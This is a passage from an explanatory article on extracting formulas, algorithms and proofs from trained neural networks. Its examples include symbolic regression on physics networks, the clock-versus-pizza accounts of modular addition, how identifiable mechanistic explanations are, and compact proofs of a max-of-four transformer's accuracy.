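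They then hid the densest fifth of the halos, those with δ above 1, and repeated the whole procedure on the rest. The search returned a formula of the same form. With its constants fitted to the same reduced data, it compared with the network as follows:

| | Average error on the halos used for training | Average error on the hidden, denser halos |
|---|---|---|
| Network | 0.0634 | 0.142 |
| Formula | 0.0811 | 0.0892 |

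The formula was less accurate than the network it came from on halos like those in the training data, but much more accurate on halos unlike them. One likely reason is that networks of this kind tend to extrapolate in straight lines beyond their training data, whereas the formula continues to curve.

Anyone can use this formula without the network, and it was new when Cranmer and colleagues published it. But the hidden halos came from the same simulation as the others, so the test supports the formula as a summary of that simulated universe. Testing whether it holds for real halos would require astronomical observations.

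### SymTorch

SymTorch is a software package that distils any chosen part of a network, and can then put the formula in that part's place. Tan and colleagues repeated the force-law experiments with it for electric charges, springs, and forces that weaken as 1/r and 1/r². They trained the networks in five ways and fitted two message components for each force, so every training method had eight chances to yield the right form:

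| How the messages were restricted | Correct forms out of 8 |
|---|---|
| 100 components, no restriction | 4 |
| 100 components, penalty on large values | 6 |
| 100 components, penalty for departing from random noise | 4 |
| Only two components | 8 |
| 100 components, gradually pruned to two | 8 |

A few of these successes were partial, for example because a formula contained only one of the two coordinates. Symbolic regression on the raw data, without a network, failed to recover the forces at all.

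Differences in accuracy do not explain these results. For the inverse-square force, the unrestricted network predicted slightly better than the two-component network, with an average error of 24.07 compared with 25.25. Yet it yielded the law in only one message out of two, while the two-component network yielded it in both.

Tan and colleagues also distilled networks that had learned, from only ten data points each, how heat spreads, how a wave travels and how a damped spring swings. For heat, the extracted and true formulas were

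extracted: sin(3.144x) × e^(−1.981t)

true: sin(3.142x) × e^(−1.974t)

This is impressively close, but the researchers had already supplied the law by penalising the network during training for violating the heat equation. SymTorch recovered a solution to that equation and a good estimate of one unknown constant in it.

Tan and colleagues distilled formulas from a network trained on the Lorenz system, a set of three equations whose solutions are chaotic, meaning that tiny differences at the start soon become large. They mixed the three variables into ten measurement channels and trained the network on a single long trajectory. The network had to compress the channels back to three numbers before predicting how those numbers would change. On a later stretch of that trajectory, the network's mean squared error was 8.18, compared with 15.65 for the formulas. But on 200 new trajectories with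 random starting points, the formulas did much better than the network. The formulas differed from the textbook equations, partly because the network had learned its own coordinates, but their solutions traced the same two-lobed shape.

The formulas did not match the network very closely, but they predicted the system better than it did. Tan and colleagues suggest that the network had fitted peculiarities of the one trajectory it was trained on. Short formulas presumably could not reproduce those peculiarities. The same effect may have helped the dark-matter formula.

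Results for language models were weaker. Tan and colleagues asked Llama-3.2-1B, a small model, to add pairs of three-digit numbers, and fitted formulas to its answers. The correct formula, x₀ + x₁, was on the Pareto front, but a longer formula with small correction terms scored better. They interpret the corrections as systematic errors in the model's arithmetic. That is possible, but one of the terms divides by x₀ − 70.16, which looks more like a fit to scattered mistakes than a description of the model's method.

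In another experiment, they replaced parts of Qwen2.5-1.5B, a language model with 28 layers, each containing a block that transforms 1,536 numbers. They compressed the block's input to 32 numbers and its output to eight, then fitted a formula for each of the eight. Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next piece of text, rose from 10.79 to 11.24 with one block replaced, to 17.17 with seven and to 30.52 with ten. The version with seven replacements processed text about 19% faster. For a single block, compression alone raised perplexity as much as compression and formulas together, so the formulas themselves added little error. But their variables are unnamed mixtures of the model's internal activity, so the formulas are a way to save computing time rather than a theory of language.

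### Accurate orbits without Newton's law

Symbolic regression always returns a formula, even when there is no law to find. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang et al., 2025) gives a clear example. It trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, on ten million simulated solar systems. The transformer learned to predict each planet's next position with an R² above 0.9999, even in systems it had not seen before.

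To find out whether the network had learned Newton's law of gravitation, they trained it further on examples of the force on each planet. They then applied symbolic regression to its force predictions, with the two masses and the distance as variables. Newton's law is

F ∝ m₁m₂ ÷ r²

The search returned a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems. Two of them, F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)) and F ∝ sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁), make no physical sense. For a comparison model that received the true masses, relative positions and velocities, the search returned Newton's law on every sample, so the search did not cause the errors. When the right answer is unknown, disagreement between samples is a useful warning sign. The dark-matter formula, by contrast, kept its form when Cranmer and colleagues removed a fifth of the data.

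*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) examines why the orbit network failed. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated every bin as a separate symbol, so at the start of training the network represented neighbouring bins as no more related than distant ones. The trained network represented positions in space too roughly to compute distances, let alone forces.

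Liu and colleagues used continuous coordinates instead, and added noise to the training inputs so that small errors would not build up. They then varied how many past positions the network could use, and tested how accurately they could read different physical quantities from its activations:

| Past positions available | R² for the shape of the ellipse | R² for the force |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | about 0.998 | about 0.9 |
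| 2 | about 0.9 | about 0.999 |

The network given a long history of positions seems to fit an ellipse to them and continue along it, as Kepler did. When the network is given only two positions, it instead represents the force, as Newton did. The network with the longer history predicted future positions more accurately because an ellipse fitted to many points is less sensitive to noise.

Good prediction is therefore evidence that a network has found some regularity, but it is poor evidence of which one. Kepler's ellipses and Newton's force give the same path for a single planet orbiting a fixed sun, so accurate predictions of such orbits can't show which of them a network uses. Testing the network on a question where the two differ can show this, such as how strong the force is or where the planet goes when a passing star disturbs it.

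Posner and colleagues draw a stronger conclusion from the orbit experiment. They argue that researchers cannot simply extract an explanation after training, and have to encourage the network to organise what it learns into reusable mechanisms while it is learning. The force-law experiments support this, since they succeeded only when researchers restricted the messages. But the researchers used their knowledge of the law to design those restrictions. Cranmer and colleagues knew that forces act between pairs and add up, and Liu and colleagues chose two positions because two are enough for Newtonian mechanics. In a field where nobody knows the form of the law, researchers would have to guess which restrictions to impose. Liu and colleagues also tested for quantities they already knew to look for, rather than extracting an equation.

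### New results from real measurements

Most of the equations found so far are rediscoveries, and even the dark-matter formula describes a simulation. Bartlett and colleagues don't expect symbolic regression to produce many new fundamental laws. They see more promise in complex systems where researchers understand the basic physics but cannot derive the overall behaviour.

One such system is dusty plasma, an electrically charged gas with small solid particles floating in it, as in Saturn's rings. In *Learning force laws in many-body systems*, Yu, Abdelaleem and colleagues (2023) filmed nine to 18 plastic particles in argon plasma and tracked them in three dimensions. The particles carry negative charge and repel each other, but charged gas streams past them and leaves a wake beneath each one, so one particle can push another harder than the other pushes back.

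Yu and colleagues trained three networks together, one each for the force between two particles, the force from the surroundings, and drag. In five experiments, the sum of the networks' outputs predicted accelerations in held-out stretches of motion with an R² above 0.99. They point out that this shows only that the sum is right, because an error in one network could cancel an error in another. So they calculated each particle's mass twice, once from its drag and once from the forces between particles, and the two values agreed. The orbit experiment's predictions were also accurate, but it had no such check on what produced them.

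They then took particles at the same height and fitted the learned force to a standard formula:

force = (A ÷ ρ) × (1/ρ + 1/λ) × e^(−ρ/λ)

A is a constant that depends on the charges, ρ is the horizontal distance between the particles, and λ is the screening length, which sets how quickly the plasma weakens the force with distance. λ turned out to be longer for larger particles, although physicists usually assume that it depends only on the plasma. In the experiments, a particle's charge was proportional to its mass raised to a power that ranged from 0.30 to 0.80 and increased with gas pressure. The simplest theory predicts a power of 1/3.

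These two findings about real particles are new. However, people chose an existing force formula without any symbolic search, and Yu and colleagues saw that it differed systematically from the learned force. The held-out data came from the same recordings as the training data, so repeating the experiment in another laboratory would be a stronger test.

Engineers have extracted equations from measurements too, though of a more local kind. Seabourne and Cicirello (2026), in *Dissipative Lagrangian Neural Networks for the Interpretable Modelling of Passive Mechanical Systems*, modelled an industrial robot with six joints. One part of their network represents inertia and stored energy, and another represents friction in the form

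friction force = −D × velocity

where D is a table of numbers that the design keeps positive (in the matrix sense), so that this part can only take energy out of the motion. Without that constraint, the friction part could absorb effects such as gravity, and a formula distilled from it would be about something other than friction. The distilled formulas remained highly accurate and ran faster than the network. They are equations for one robot, which is all that its controller needs.

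### Checking a formula against known theory

Theory can also support a formula. In the invented example, d = 4.9 × t × t follows from the assumption that a dropped ball accelerates at a constant 9.8 metres per second squared. The version with the sine fits the measurements slightly better but does not follow from that assumption.

Some programs now check automatically whether a formula follows from existing theory. They usually start from data rather than a network, but the same check would work on a formula distilled from one. *AI Descartes* (2021) generates candidate formulas by symbolic regression and tries to prove each one from axioms that express existing knowledge. When a proof fails, it measures how far the candidate's predictions are from those of the formula that the axioms imply. According to King, it can also prove that a candidate contradicts the axioms.

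AI Descartes assumes that the axioms are complete and consistent, so a formula that describes a new effect would look like a mistake. *Evolving Scientific Discovery by Unifying Data and Background Knowledge with AI Hilbert* (Cory-Wright, Cornelio and Dash, 2023) relaxes this requirement. AI Hilbert searches directly for laws that agree with both the data and the axioms. It can work with axioms that are only partly correct, though the computation may then take much longer. It handles only laws and axioms that can be written as polynomial equations and inequalities. The laws it has rediscovered include Kepler's third law, the equation for flow through a pipe and the formula for the power of gravitational waves.

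A third system, AI-Noether, starts from a formula that fits the data but does not follow from the accepted axioms. It proposes new axioms that would imply the formula, either by adding to the old axioms or by replacing some of them (*Bridging the Gap Between Scientific Laws Derived by AI Systems*, 2025). Because a new axiom is chosen to imply the formula, the formula is not evidence for the axiom. Scientists would still have to derive another prediction from the axiom and test it.

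## Can the algorithm a network has learned be written down?

A formula can match a network's outputs without describing the algorithm, the series of steps the network uses to compute them. Researchers have looked for algorithms most thoroughly in small networks that add whole numbers modulo n, keeping only the remainder after dividing by n. A clock face adds modulo 12, so 10 o'clock plus three hours is 1 o'clock. Researchers like this task because they already understand the arithmetic completely, so anything new they learn is about the network.

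### Addition as rotation

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a small transformer to add modulo 113, using 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. It soon got all of those pairs right, but it did badly on the others until about 10,000 rounds of training, when its accuracy on them climbed to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed improvement grokking. From the weights and activations, Nanda and colleagues worked out the algorithm that the network had learned:

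1. Put a and b on a circle, at the angles 2πka/n and 2πkb/n, and store the sine and cosine of each angle. The whole number k is the frequency. It sets how many times the numbers from 0 to n − 1 wind around the circle.
2. Find the sine and cosine of the sum of the two angles, using cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y and the matching rule for sines.
3. Give each possible answer c the score cos(2πk(a + b − c)/n), which is highest when c is the right answer.
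4. Do this for a few frequencies, add up the scores, and choose the answer with the highest total.

Take n = 7, a = 3 and b = 5. The sum is 8, so the right answer is 1. With k = 1, neighbouring numbers are 51.4° apart on the circle. The angles for 3 and 5 are 154.3° and 257.1°, which add up to 411.4°. That is a full turn plus 51.4°, the position of 1. The scores are:

| Answer c | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 1 and 2 together | k = 1, 2 and 3 together |
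|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (correct) | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 0 and 2 | 0.62 | −0.22 | 0.40 | −0.50 |
| 3 and 6 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −1.12 | −0.50 |
| 4 and 5 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.28 | −0.50 |

With one frequency, the right answer beats its neighbours by only 0.38, so a small error in the network's arithmetic could change the result. With two frequencies the lead is 1.60, and with three it is 3.50. The right answer gets the top score at every frequency, whereas a wrong answer that is close to it on one circle is usually far away on another. (For n = 7 there are only three frequencies to use, because k = 4, 5 and 6 give the same scores as 3, 2 and 1.)

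The network for n = 113 used five frequencies, 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. A sum of five cosines accounted for 95% of the variation in its roughly 1.4 million scores. When Nanda and colleagues replaced the network's scores with this sum, its loss (the error that training minimises) fell by about 80%. When they instead deleted the ten patterns of activity that carry the sines and cosines for those frequencies, the loss rose to 5.27, which is worse than random guessing. These results are strong evidence that the formula is faithful, because it can replace the network's own scores and the network fails without the parts that the formula describes.

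The account also explained grokking. Nanda and colleagues measured how much the network relied on the five frequencies at each stage of training. The rotation algorithm formed gradually between rounds 1,400 and 9,400, but accuracy on new pairs stayed low during this period, so accuracy alone could not reveal the change. The sudden improvement came afterwards, as the network lost the answers it had memorised at the start.

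Researchers have since found the same trigonometric structure in other kinds of network. *Low Rank and Sparse Fourier Structure in Recurrent Networks* (2025) reports it in a network that reads its inputs one at a time, and confirms that accuracy depends on those frequencies by changing the weights. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) tested an image-generating network that received pictures standing for a and b and had to draw the picture for their sum. One layer held separate sines and cosines of a and b, and a later layer held their products, as step 2 requires.

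### The clock and the pizza

Step 2 requires multiplication, which a transformer can do in its attention layer because that layer mixes the inputs in proportions that depend on the inputs. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) removed this way of multiplying by holding the proportions constant, then trained networks to add modulo 59. The networks still learned the task, so they must have used another method.

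Zhong and colleagues named the earlier algorithm the clock and the new one the pizza. A pizza network also places a and b on a circle, but then takes the point halfway between them. Writing θ for 2πk/n, the midpoint is

cos(θ(a − b)/2) × ( cos(θ(a + b)/2), sin(θ(a + b)/2) )

The pair in brackets depends only on a + b, so all pairs with the same sum have their midpoints on one line through the centre. The lines for different sums divide the disc into slices, and the network only has to find the slice that contains the midpoint. For this it needs absolute values, which an ordinary layer computes easily. The score for c becomes

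|cos(θ(a − b)/2)| × cos(θ(a + b − c))

The second factor is the clock's score. The first factor lowers the score when a and b are far apart on the circle, because their midpoint is then near the centre, where all the slices meet. For 3 and 5 modulo 7, the first factor is 0.62 at k = 1 and 0.22 at k = 2. The right answer has a total score of 0.85 and the next best has 0.34, so the lead is 0.51, compared with 1.60 for the clock.

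Extra frequencies therefore help a pizza network in a second way. The numbers 0 and 3 are 154° apart at k = 1, which gives a factor of only 0.22, but 51° apart at k = 2, which gives a factor of 0.90.

Several measurements ruled out the clock for the networks with constant attention. Small changes to a and to b affect the scores in the same way in a pizza, but generally not in a clock. On a scale where 100% means identical effects, Zhong and colleagues measured 99% with constant attention and 33% with ordinary attention. With constant attention, the score of the right answer also depended strongly on a − b. When they isolated one circle at a time, the pizza formula accounted for 99% of the variation in the scores and the clock formula for about 75%.

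They then mixed constant and ordinary attention in different proportions. Networks switched from pizza to clock as the share of ordinary attention rose, and wider networks switched at a higher share. A design choice with no effect on the final accuracy could change the algorithm. Many networks fitted neither description. Only 34% of the one-layer networks that learned the task perfectly arranged the numbers in clean circles, and the figure was 6% to 12% for networks with two to four layers. Some of the rest used lines or more complicated curves, which Zhong and colleagues did not analyse in detail.

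Both accounts also had a gap in the middle. As Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular Addition Without Black-Boxes*, pointed out, researchers knew what went into and came out of the network's middle layer, but they had checked the connection only by trying every input. In a pizza network, this layer has to double an angle, from θ(a + b)/2 to θ(a + b). Yip and colleagues found that it does so by approximating an integral over a full turn of φ:

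∫ ReLU( cos(θ(a + b)/2 + φ) ) × cos(θc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(θ(a + b − c))

The layer's activation function, ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero. Each neuron has its own angle φ and adds one thin rectangle to the area under the curve, so the neurons together approximate an integral. The integral requires each neuron's output angle to be twice its input angle, and in the trained weights it almost exactly was. The pattern held in 150 further networks. Treating the layer as an approximate integral also gives a way to bound its error without running every input, which is a step towards proofs about such networks.

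Yip and colleagues also explained why the final scores of pizza networks often look more like the clock's formula than the pizza's. The networks use additional frequencies, at twice each main one, to compensate for pairs of numbers that are nearly opposite on the circle. Someone who fits a formula to the final scores alone could therefore easily name the wrong algorithm.

### A common template

In mathematics, a group is a set of actions that can be combined and undone. Rotations form a group, and so do the ways of reordering a list. Mathematicians can represent each action as a matrix, so that combining two actions means multiplying their matrices. For addition modulo n, these matrices can be rotations.

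Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, proposed on this basis that networks learn every group in the same way, by multiplying matrices. Stander and colleagues then examined networks trained under identical conditions to reorder lists and found a different algorithm. Their networks sorted the reorderings into classes called cosets, such as all the reorderings that move the first item to third place. Once a network has identified enough of the cosets that contain the answer, only one reordering belongs to all of them.

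McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argued that addition works this way too. They started from the Chinese Remainder Theorem. For example, if a number between 0 and 90 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7, it could be 3, 10, 17 and so on. If it also leaves a remainder of 10 when divided by 13, it must be one of 10, 23, 36 and so on. Only 10 is on both lists, so the number must be 10.

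This works because 91 = 7 × 13, but a prime such as 59 cannot be factored this way. McCracken and colleagues therefore introduced approximate cosets, which are sets of numbers close together on one of the circles. In the example with n = 7, the answers with positive scores are 0, 1 and 2 at k = 1, and 1, 4 and 5 at k = 2. Only the right answer, 1, is in both sets.

They also proved a theorem about how many frequencies a network needs. If it uses m frequencies chosen at random, then with probability at least ρ the right answer leads every other answer by more than δm, provided that

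m > (2 ln n − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)) ÷ (ln(π/δ) − 1)

Five frequencies are enough for a 90% chance of a lead greater than a tenth of the top score when n = 59, and 13 are enough when n is a million. The number needed grows only with the logarithm of n. McCracken and colleagues counted the frequencies in trained networks for many values of n and found the same logarithmic growth in clock networks, pizza networks and simpler designs.

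As a second line of evidence, they replaced the neurons in simple networks of up to four layers with sums of sine waves, and accuracy stayed perfect under a wide range of training settings. Transformers with several layers needed more complicated waves after the first layer. For n = 66, which has several factors, networks tended to learn frequencies that correspond to exact cosets.

The template covers more networks than the clock or the pizza, but in less detail. It consists of combining several overlapping clues, and doesn't specify how a network computes each one. McCracken and colleagues still described clocks and pizzas as very different ways of computing them.

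### One geometry or two?

In December 2025 the same research group went further. Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*, argued that the clock and pizza networks do not differ in any important way. They considered all the neurons for one frequency together, and looked at the numbers that enter those neurons before the bending function. Each neuron receives roughly

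cos(θa + φ₁) + cos(θb + φ₂)

They proved that if φ₁ and φ₂ are equal for every neuron, the inputs to the group of neurons form a filled disc, the shape of the pizza. If the two angles vary independently, the inputs form a torus, the surface of a ring doughnut. The clock's shape is a bare circle, which cannot occur under the theorem's assumptions.

Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues then downloaded the networks that Zhong and colleagues published. The supposed clock network contained the same disc as the pizza network. In each, two dimensions accounted for more than 99% of the variation. Across hundreds of newly trained networks, the two types were almost indistinguishable on this measure. A torus appeared only in a third design, which passed a and b to the neurons side by side without adding them first. Since a disc is a flattened torus, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues suggested that all these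 networks learn a torus or a projection of it.

The result is convincing for the first layer, but the differences that Zhong and colleagues measured at the output remain. There, two networks with the same disc inside respond differently to small changes in a and b. Whether they use one algorithm or two depends on how much detail counts as part of the algorithm. Part of the disagreement with Nanda and colleagues may have a similar cause, since they fitted formulas to the neurons' outputs, whereas the later work fitted the inputs.

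### Many explanations for one network

Everyone in the dispute over clocks and pizzas assumed that a given network has one correct explanation. Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if the data and the assumptions allow only one value for it. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, asked whether mechanistic explanations are identifiable. This differs from the question raised by the Rashomon set, in which many models fit one data set, because here many explanations may fit one model.

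They trained a tiny network, with two hidden layers of three neurons each, to compute "exclusive or". Its output is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1, which is the same as adding the inputs modulo 2. An explanation consists of an algorithm built from simple logical operations, and a map that shows which neurons carry out each operation. Two possible algorithms are:

- "a or b" and not "a and b"
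- "a and not b" or "b and not a"

The network was so small that Méloux and colleagues could search for explanations exhaustively, in the two ways that researchers normally use.

One way to look for the algorithm is to start with the network. Researchers using this approach listed every subnetwork that still gave the right answers on its own. For each one, they then listed every consistent way of reading its neurons as logical operations. They found 85 working subnetworks with an average of about 536 readings each, for a total of 45,543 explanations.

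The other way starts with a candidate algorithm. Researchers changed an intermediate value in the algorithm, made the corresponding change to the neurons, and checked whether both produced the same output. They tried only two algorithms. Both passed perfectly, and between them they fitted the network in 159 different places.

Larger networks made the problem worse. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 with the first method, and from 8 to 3,700 with the second. No network had exactly one explanation by the first method, and fewer than 2% did by the second. Training a network on several logical operations at once reduced the number of explanations, but adding operations beyond about four did not reduce it further. Preferring the simplest explanation still left more than one.

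These counts probably exaggerate the problem for larger tasks. "Exclusive or" has only four possible inputs (apart from added noise), so many descriptions can fit by luck. Matching 1.4 million scores with five cosines by luck is much harder. However, the same problem arose on a larger scale with modular addition, where a formula for the scores was compatible with more than one way of computing them. Méloux and colleagues suggest that researchers either accept several explanations, if each is useful for prediction or control, or adopt stricter tests. One such test would require an explanation to account for every part of the network, including parts it would otherwise leave out.

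In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) responded by comparing families of networks. They count two explanations as equivalent if every network that carries out one also carries out the other. To test two networks, they make many variants of each by altering parts that do not affect its behaviour on the task, then check whether they can tell from the variants' internal activity which network each came from. A result of 1 means that they cannot, so the two networks probably share an algorithm, while 0 means that they always can.

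They tried this on a task with known algorithms, deciding whether a list contains each of the numbers from 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six algorithms by hand, four based on sorting and two on counting, and made 100 networks for each. Networks with the same algorithm scored high. Different sorting algorithms averaged 0.43 against each other and only 0.01 against the counting algorithms, so the method detected differences among the sorting algorithms as well as the larger difference between sorting and counting.

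Sun and Toneva also compared language models on sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the drink to", where the model should continue with "Mary". Earlier studies had found that the GPT-2 models solve this in one way and the Pythia models in another. The scores averaged 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them.

This is a sensible way to deal with explanations that differ only in unimportant details. But Sun and Toneva did not apply it to the networks of Méloux and colleagues, so nobody knows how far it would reduce those 45,543 explanations. Researchers also have to choose a level of detail before they can call two explanations equivalent, and the two sides of the clock and pizza dispute disagree about that same choice. Finally, the method can show that two networks share an algorithm without showing what the algorithm is.

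### Extracting programs automatically

Nanda and colleagues wrote that their analysis took a lot of manual work and that larger models would need automatic methods. In 2024 Eric Michaud and colleagues introduced MIPS, a system that automates the whole process for small recurrent networks, which read their input step by step and carry a memory forward. MIPS converts the memory into whole numbers, so the network becomes a table of states and the transitions between them. It then uses symbolic regression to find a short rule that reproduces the table, and writes the rule as a Python program.

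MIPS produced correct programs for 32 of 62 tasks. GPT-4, a leading language model at the time, solved 30, and MIPS solved 13 that GPT-4 did not. The comparison is of limited interest now, because language models have become far better at programming. Also, unlike GPT-4, MIPS derives its programs from the network's own states. A program that a language model writes from a description of the task may be correct, but it is no evidence of how a particular network does the task.

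The method requires a memory that fits into a small table of whole numbers, which is a reasonable assumption for simple algorithms but not for a large language model. For transformers, testing a candidate algorithm against a network can be automated, but according to Sun and Toneva, researchers still propose the candidates in a largely ad hoc way and often do not know how to write one for complicated tasks.

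### Why training produces these algorithms

A statement about one trained network is weak evidence about others. A theory would predict, before training, what a whole class of networks will learn.

One of the first results of this kind concerns the margin, the amount by which the right answer's score exceeds that of the best wrong answer. Andrey Gromov had built by hand a network with one hidden layer that adds modulo n. Each neuron handles a single frequency, and the network uses every frequency. In 2023 Morwani and colleagues proved that a solution of this form has the largest possible margin for weights of a given size. Training with a small penalty on large weights tends to favour large margins, so the theorem helps explain why trained networks contain sine waves.

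The numbers for n = 7 show why using every frequency is best. Suppose a network can divide a total strength of 1 among its frequencies in any way. At each frequency, the scores of the seven answers add up to zero. The right answer scores 1, so the six wrong ones add up to −1 and average −1/6. The best wrong answer cannot score below that average, which means that the margin can never exceed 1 + 1/6, or about 1.17. A single frequency gives a margin of 0.38, two equal ones give 0.80, and all three give exactly 1.17. (The real theorem limits the size of the weights and covers the whole network, so its proof is harder.)

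The theorem does not cover the network that Nanda and colleagues studied, which used five of its 56 frequencies. McCracken and colleagues found that networks use a few frequencies, rather than all of them, when they have more than one hidden layer or learn their own representation of the input numbers. They acknowledge that the reason is an open question.

Other results explain individual neurons. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) describes how each neuron gradually loses all but one of its frequencies during training. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) traces which frequency remains to the neuron's random starting weights. This explains why two training runs can end with different frequencies but the same overall algorithm.

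*Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) proves that if such a network's weights are cosines with random starting angles, and each neuron's output angle is the sum of its two input angles, then the network adds correctly with a probability that approaches 1 as the number of neurons grows. The random angles play a similar role to the rectangles in the integral that Yip and colleagues found, because adding neurons brings the sum closer to the exact value. The theorem shows that these weights are sufficient, but not that training always finds them.

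*Sequential Group Composition* (Marchetti, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) extended the theory from two inputs to a sequence of any length, and from addition to any finite group. For example, a network might have to predict the combined effect of a series of moves on a Rubik's Cube. For general groups, building blocks called irreducible representations replace frequencies. Marchetti and colleagues proved that a two-layer network with very small starting weights learns one building block at a time. They can calculate the order in advance from how the inputs are encoded.

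Neurons with tiny weights hardly affect the output. Each slowly turns towards the pattern that best matches the remaining error. When some have grown large enough to affect the output noticeably, they quickly remove that part of the error, and the process repeats with what is left. The error therefore falls in steps, separated by long flat stretches.

The same work shows how a network's design affects the algorithm. A two-layer network needs on the order of 2ᵏ neurons to combine k elements all at once. A recurrent network can combine them one after another in k steps, and a deep network can combine neighbouring pairs, then pairs of pairs, in about log₂ k layers. For 32 elements, that means about four billion neurons, 32 steps or five layers. However, Marchetti and colleagues built the efficient deep networks by hand. Their proof about what training finds applies to the two-layer networks,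 and it assumes a special bending function, special learning rates and the tiny starting weights.

This is closer to a theory than anything that researchers have extracted from a single network, because it uses a few principles to predict what happens for every finite group. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, think that such results are the beginning of a general science, which they call learning mechanics. They point to five kinds of progress:

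- simplified cases that people can solve exactly
- limits, such as infinitely wide networks, in which the mathematics becomes simpler
- short empirical laws, for example about how performance improves with scale
- ways to separate the effects of training settings from everything else
- patterns that recur across very different networks

Their best argument is that networks are unusually easy to experiment on. Researchers know the exact rule that changes the weights, and they can record every weight and activation at every step. Few other sciences have such complete data. Networks are still hard to understand because millions or billions of weights affect one another, and nobody has a simple description of real training data such as human language.

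Simon and colleagues liken learning mechanics, the theory they expect, to physics, and mechanistic interpretability to biology. Learning mechanics would mostly predict averages and other coarse quantities, and they expect it to break down in many small or specially designed cases. Networks that add modulo n may well be among those cases. Even a mature theory might predict how quickly a large network learns and how large its errors will be, but still leave researchers to reverse-engineer the network to find out which algorithm it had learned.

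## Can a description of a network be turned into a proof about it?

Nanda and colleagues tested their account of modular addition by experiment, and an experiment covers only the inputs it tests. Their network has few enough possible inputs to test them all, but most networks have far too many. A proof can cover every input without anyone running the network on each one.

*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) presents a way to turn a description of a network into a proof about its accuracy. The theorem has the form "on inputs drawn at random from this distribution, this network is right at least 95% of the time". Anyone could prove that by running the network on every input and counting the right answers, so the aim is a much shorter proof.

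### A calculation that works on any weights

A compact proof has two parts:

1. a calculation that takes a network's weights and returns a number
2. a general theorem, which says that for every network of a given design, whatever its weights, this number is no higher than the network's true accuracy

People prove the general theorem once, then run the calculation on a particular network. If the calculation returns 0.95, that network is right at least 95% of the time. The record of the calculation completes the proof. Gross and colleagues measure a proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations in this record, because the general theorem is short even compared with a list of the weights.

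A calculation that always returns zero meets the requirement, since no accuracy is below zero. So does running the network on every input, which gives the exact accuracy but takes the longest. To do better than these two extremes, the prover needs to know something about how the network works.

The prover also has to assume the worst about anything the description leaves out. If a description covers the main part of a network but omits a small correction, the prover works out a limit on the correction's size and assumes that, on every input, it does as much damage as that limit allows. Deleting the correction in an experiment and seeing whether the answers change isn't enough for a proof, because the correction could be large on some input that nobody tried.

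For example, suppose the main part gives the right answer a lead of 5 points. If the correction provably reduces that lead by at most 3, the network is certainly right. If the best limit anyone can prove is 6, the prover has to count the answer as wrong, even if the correction never actually reduces the lead by more than 1. The guaranteed accuracy therefore never exceeds the true accuracy and can be far below it.

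### The largest of four numbers

Gross and colleagues trained 151 small transformers to pick out the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. Each network has one attention layer and no other nonlinear layer. The 64⁴ possible inputs, about 16.8 million, are few enough to check them all for comparison.

They reverse-engineered one of the networks and found that it works in two steps:

1. Give each of the four numbers a share of attention that grows steeply with its size. An increase of 1 multiplies the share by about 3.4.
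2. Copy the numbers to the output in proportion to their shares, and choose the one with the highest score.

A difficult input is 31, 30, 30, 30. The shares are in the ratio 3.4 to 1 to 1 to 1, so 31 gets about 53%, slightly more than the 47% that the three 30s get together. If the other three numbers are 20s, 31 gets almost everything. The order of the numbers and a direct connection from the last number to the output have very little effect. Measurements on the other 150 networks fitted the same description.

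The description makes shorter proofs possible. Because the attention layer takes a weighted average, a mixture of smaller numbers does roughly no more harm than the most harmful of them does alone. One example is the input 40, 5, 12, 20. The network gives its answer at the last position, so the proof treats the 20 separately. If the network is right on inputs made up of 40, 20 and copies of 5, and on inputs made up of 40, 20 and copies of 12, then it is right on the original. The proof has to consider only combinations of three numbers instead of four, so Gross and colleagues call it the cubic proof.

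Still shorter proofs avoid going through all combinations of three. They put limits on different parts of the network separately, and this can go badly wrong. Here is an invented example with two parts that both depend on the same input:

| Input | Part A adds | Part B adds | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | −8, give or take 1 | 1 to 3 |
| 2 | 0 | 2, give or take 1 | 1 to 3 |

The total is never below 1, but a prover who takes the worst value of each part separately gets 0 − 9 = −9, which combines two values that cannot occur together. The prover can avoid this by first moving the average of part B into part A. Part A then adds 2 for either input, and subtracting the leftover 1 gives the correct minimum. This requires knowing which parts vary with which inputs, which the description of the network provides.

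The results, averaged over the 151 networks, were:

| Proof | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy | Numbers left unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 2⁴⁷ (140 trillion) | 99.92% | 2³⁰ |
| Cubic | 2²⁵ (34 million) | 95.3% | 2¹⁴ |
| Shorter | 2²¹ (2 million) | 70.2% | 2¹³ |
| Shorter, without moving averages | 2²¹ (2 million) | 34.9% | 2¹³ |

The last column estimates how many numbers someone would still have to look up to describe the network's behaviour completely. If we treat the network as a black box, they would need 64 scores for each of 64⁴ inputs, or 2³⁰ numbers.

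### Proof length as a measure of understanding

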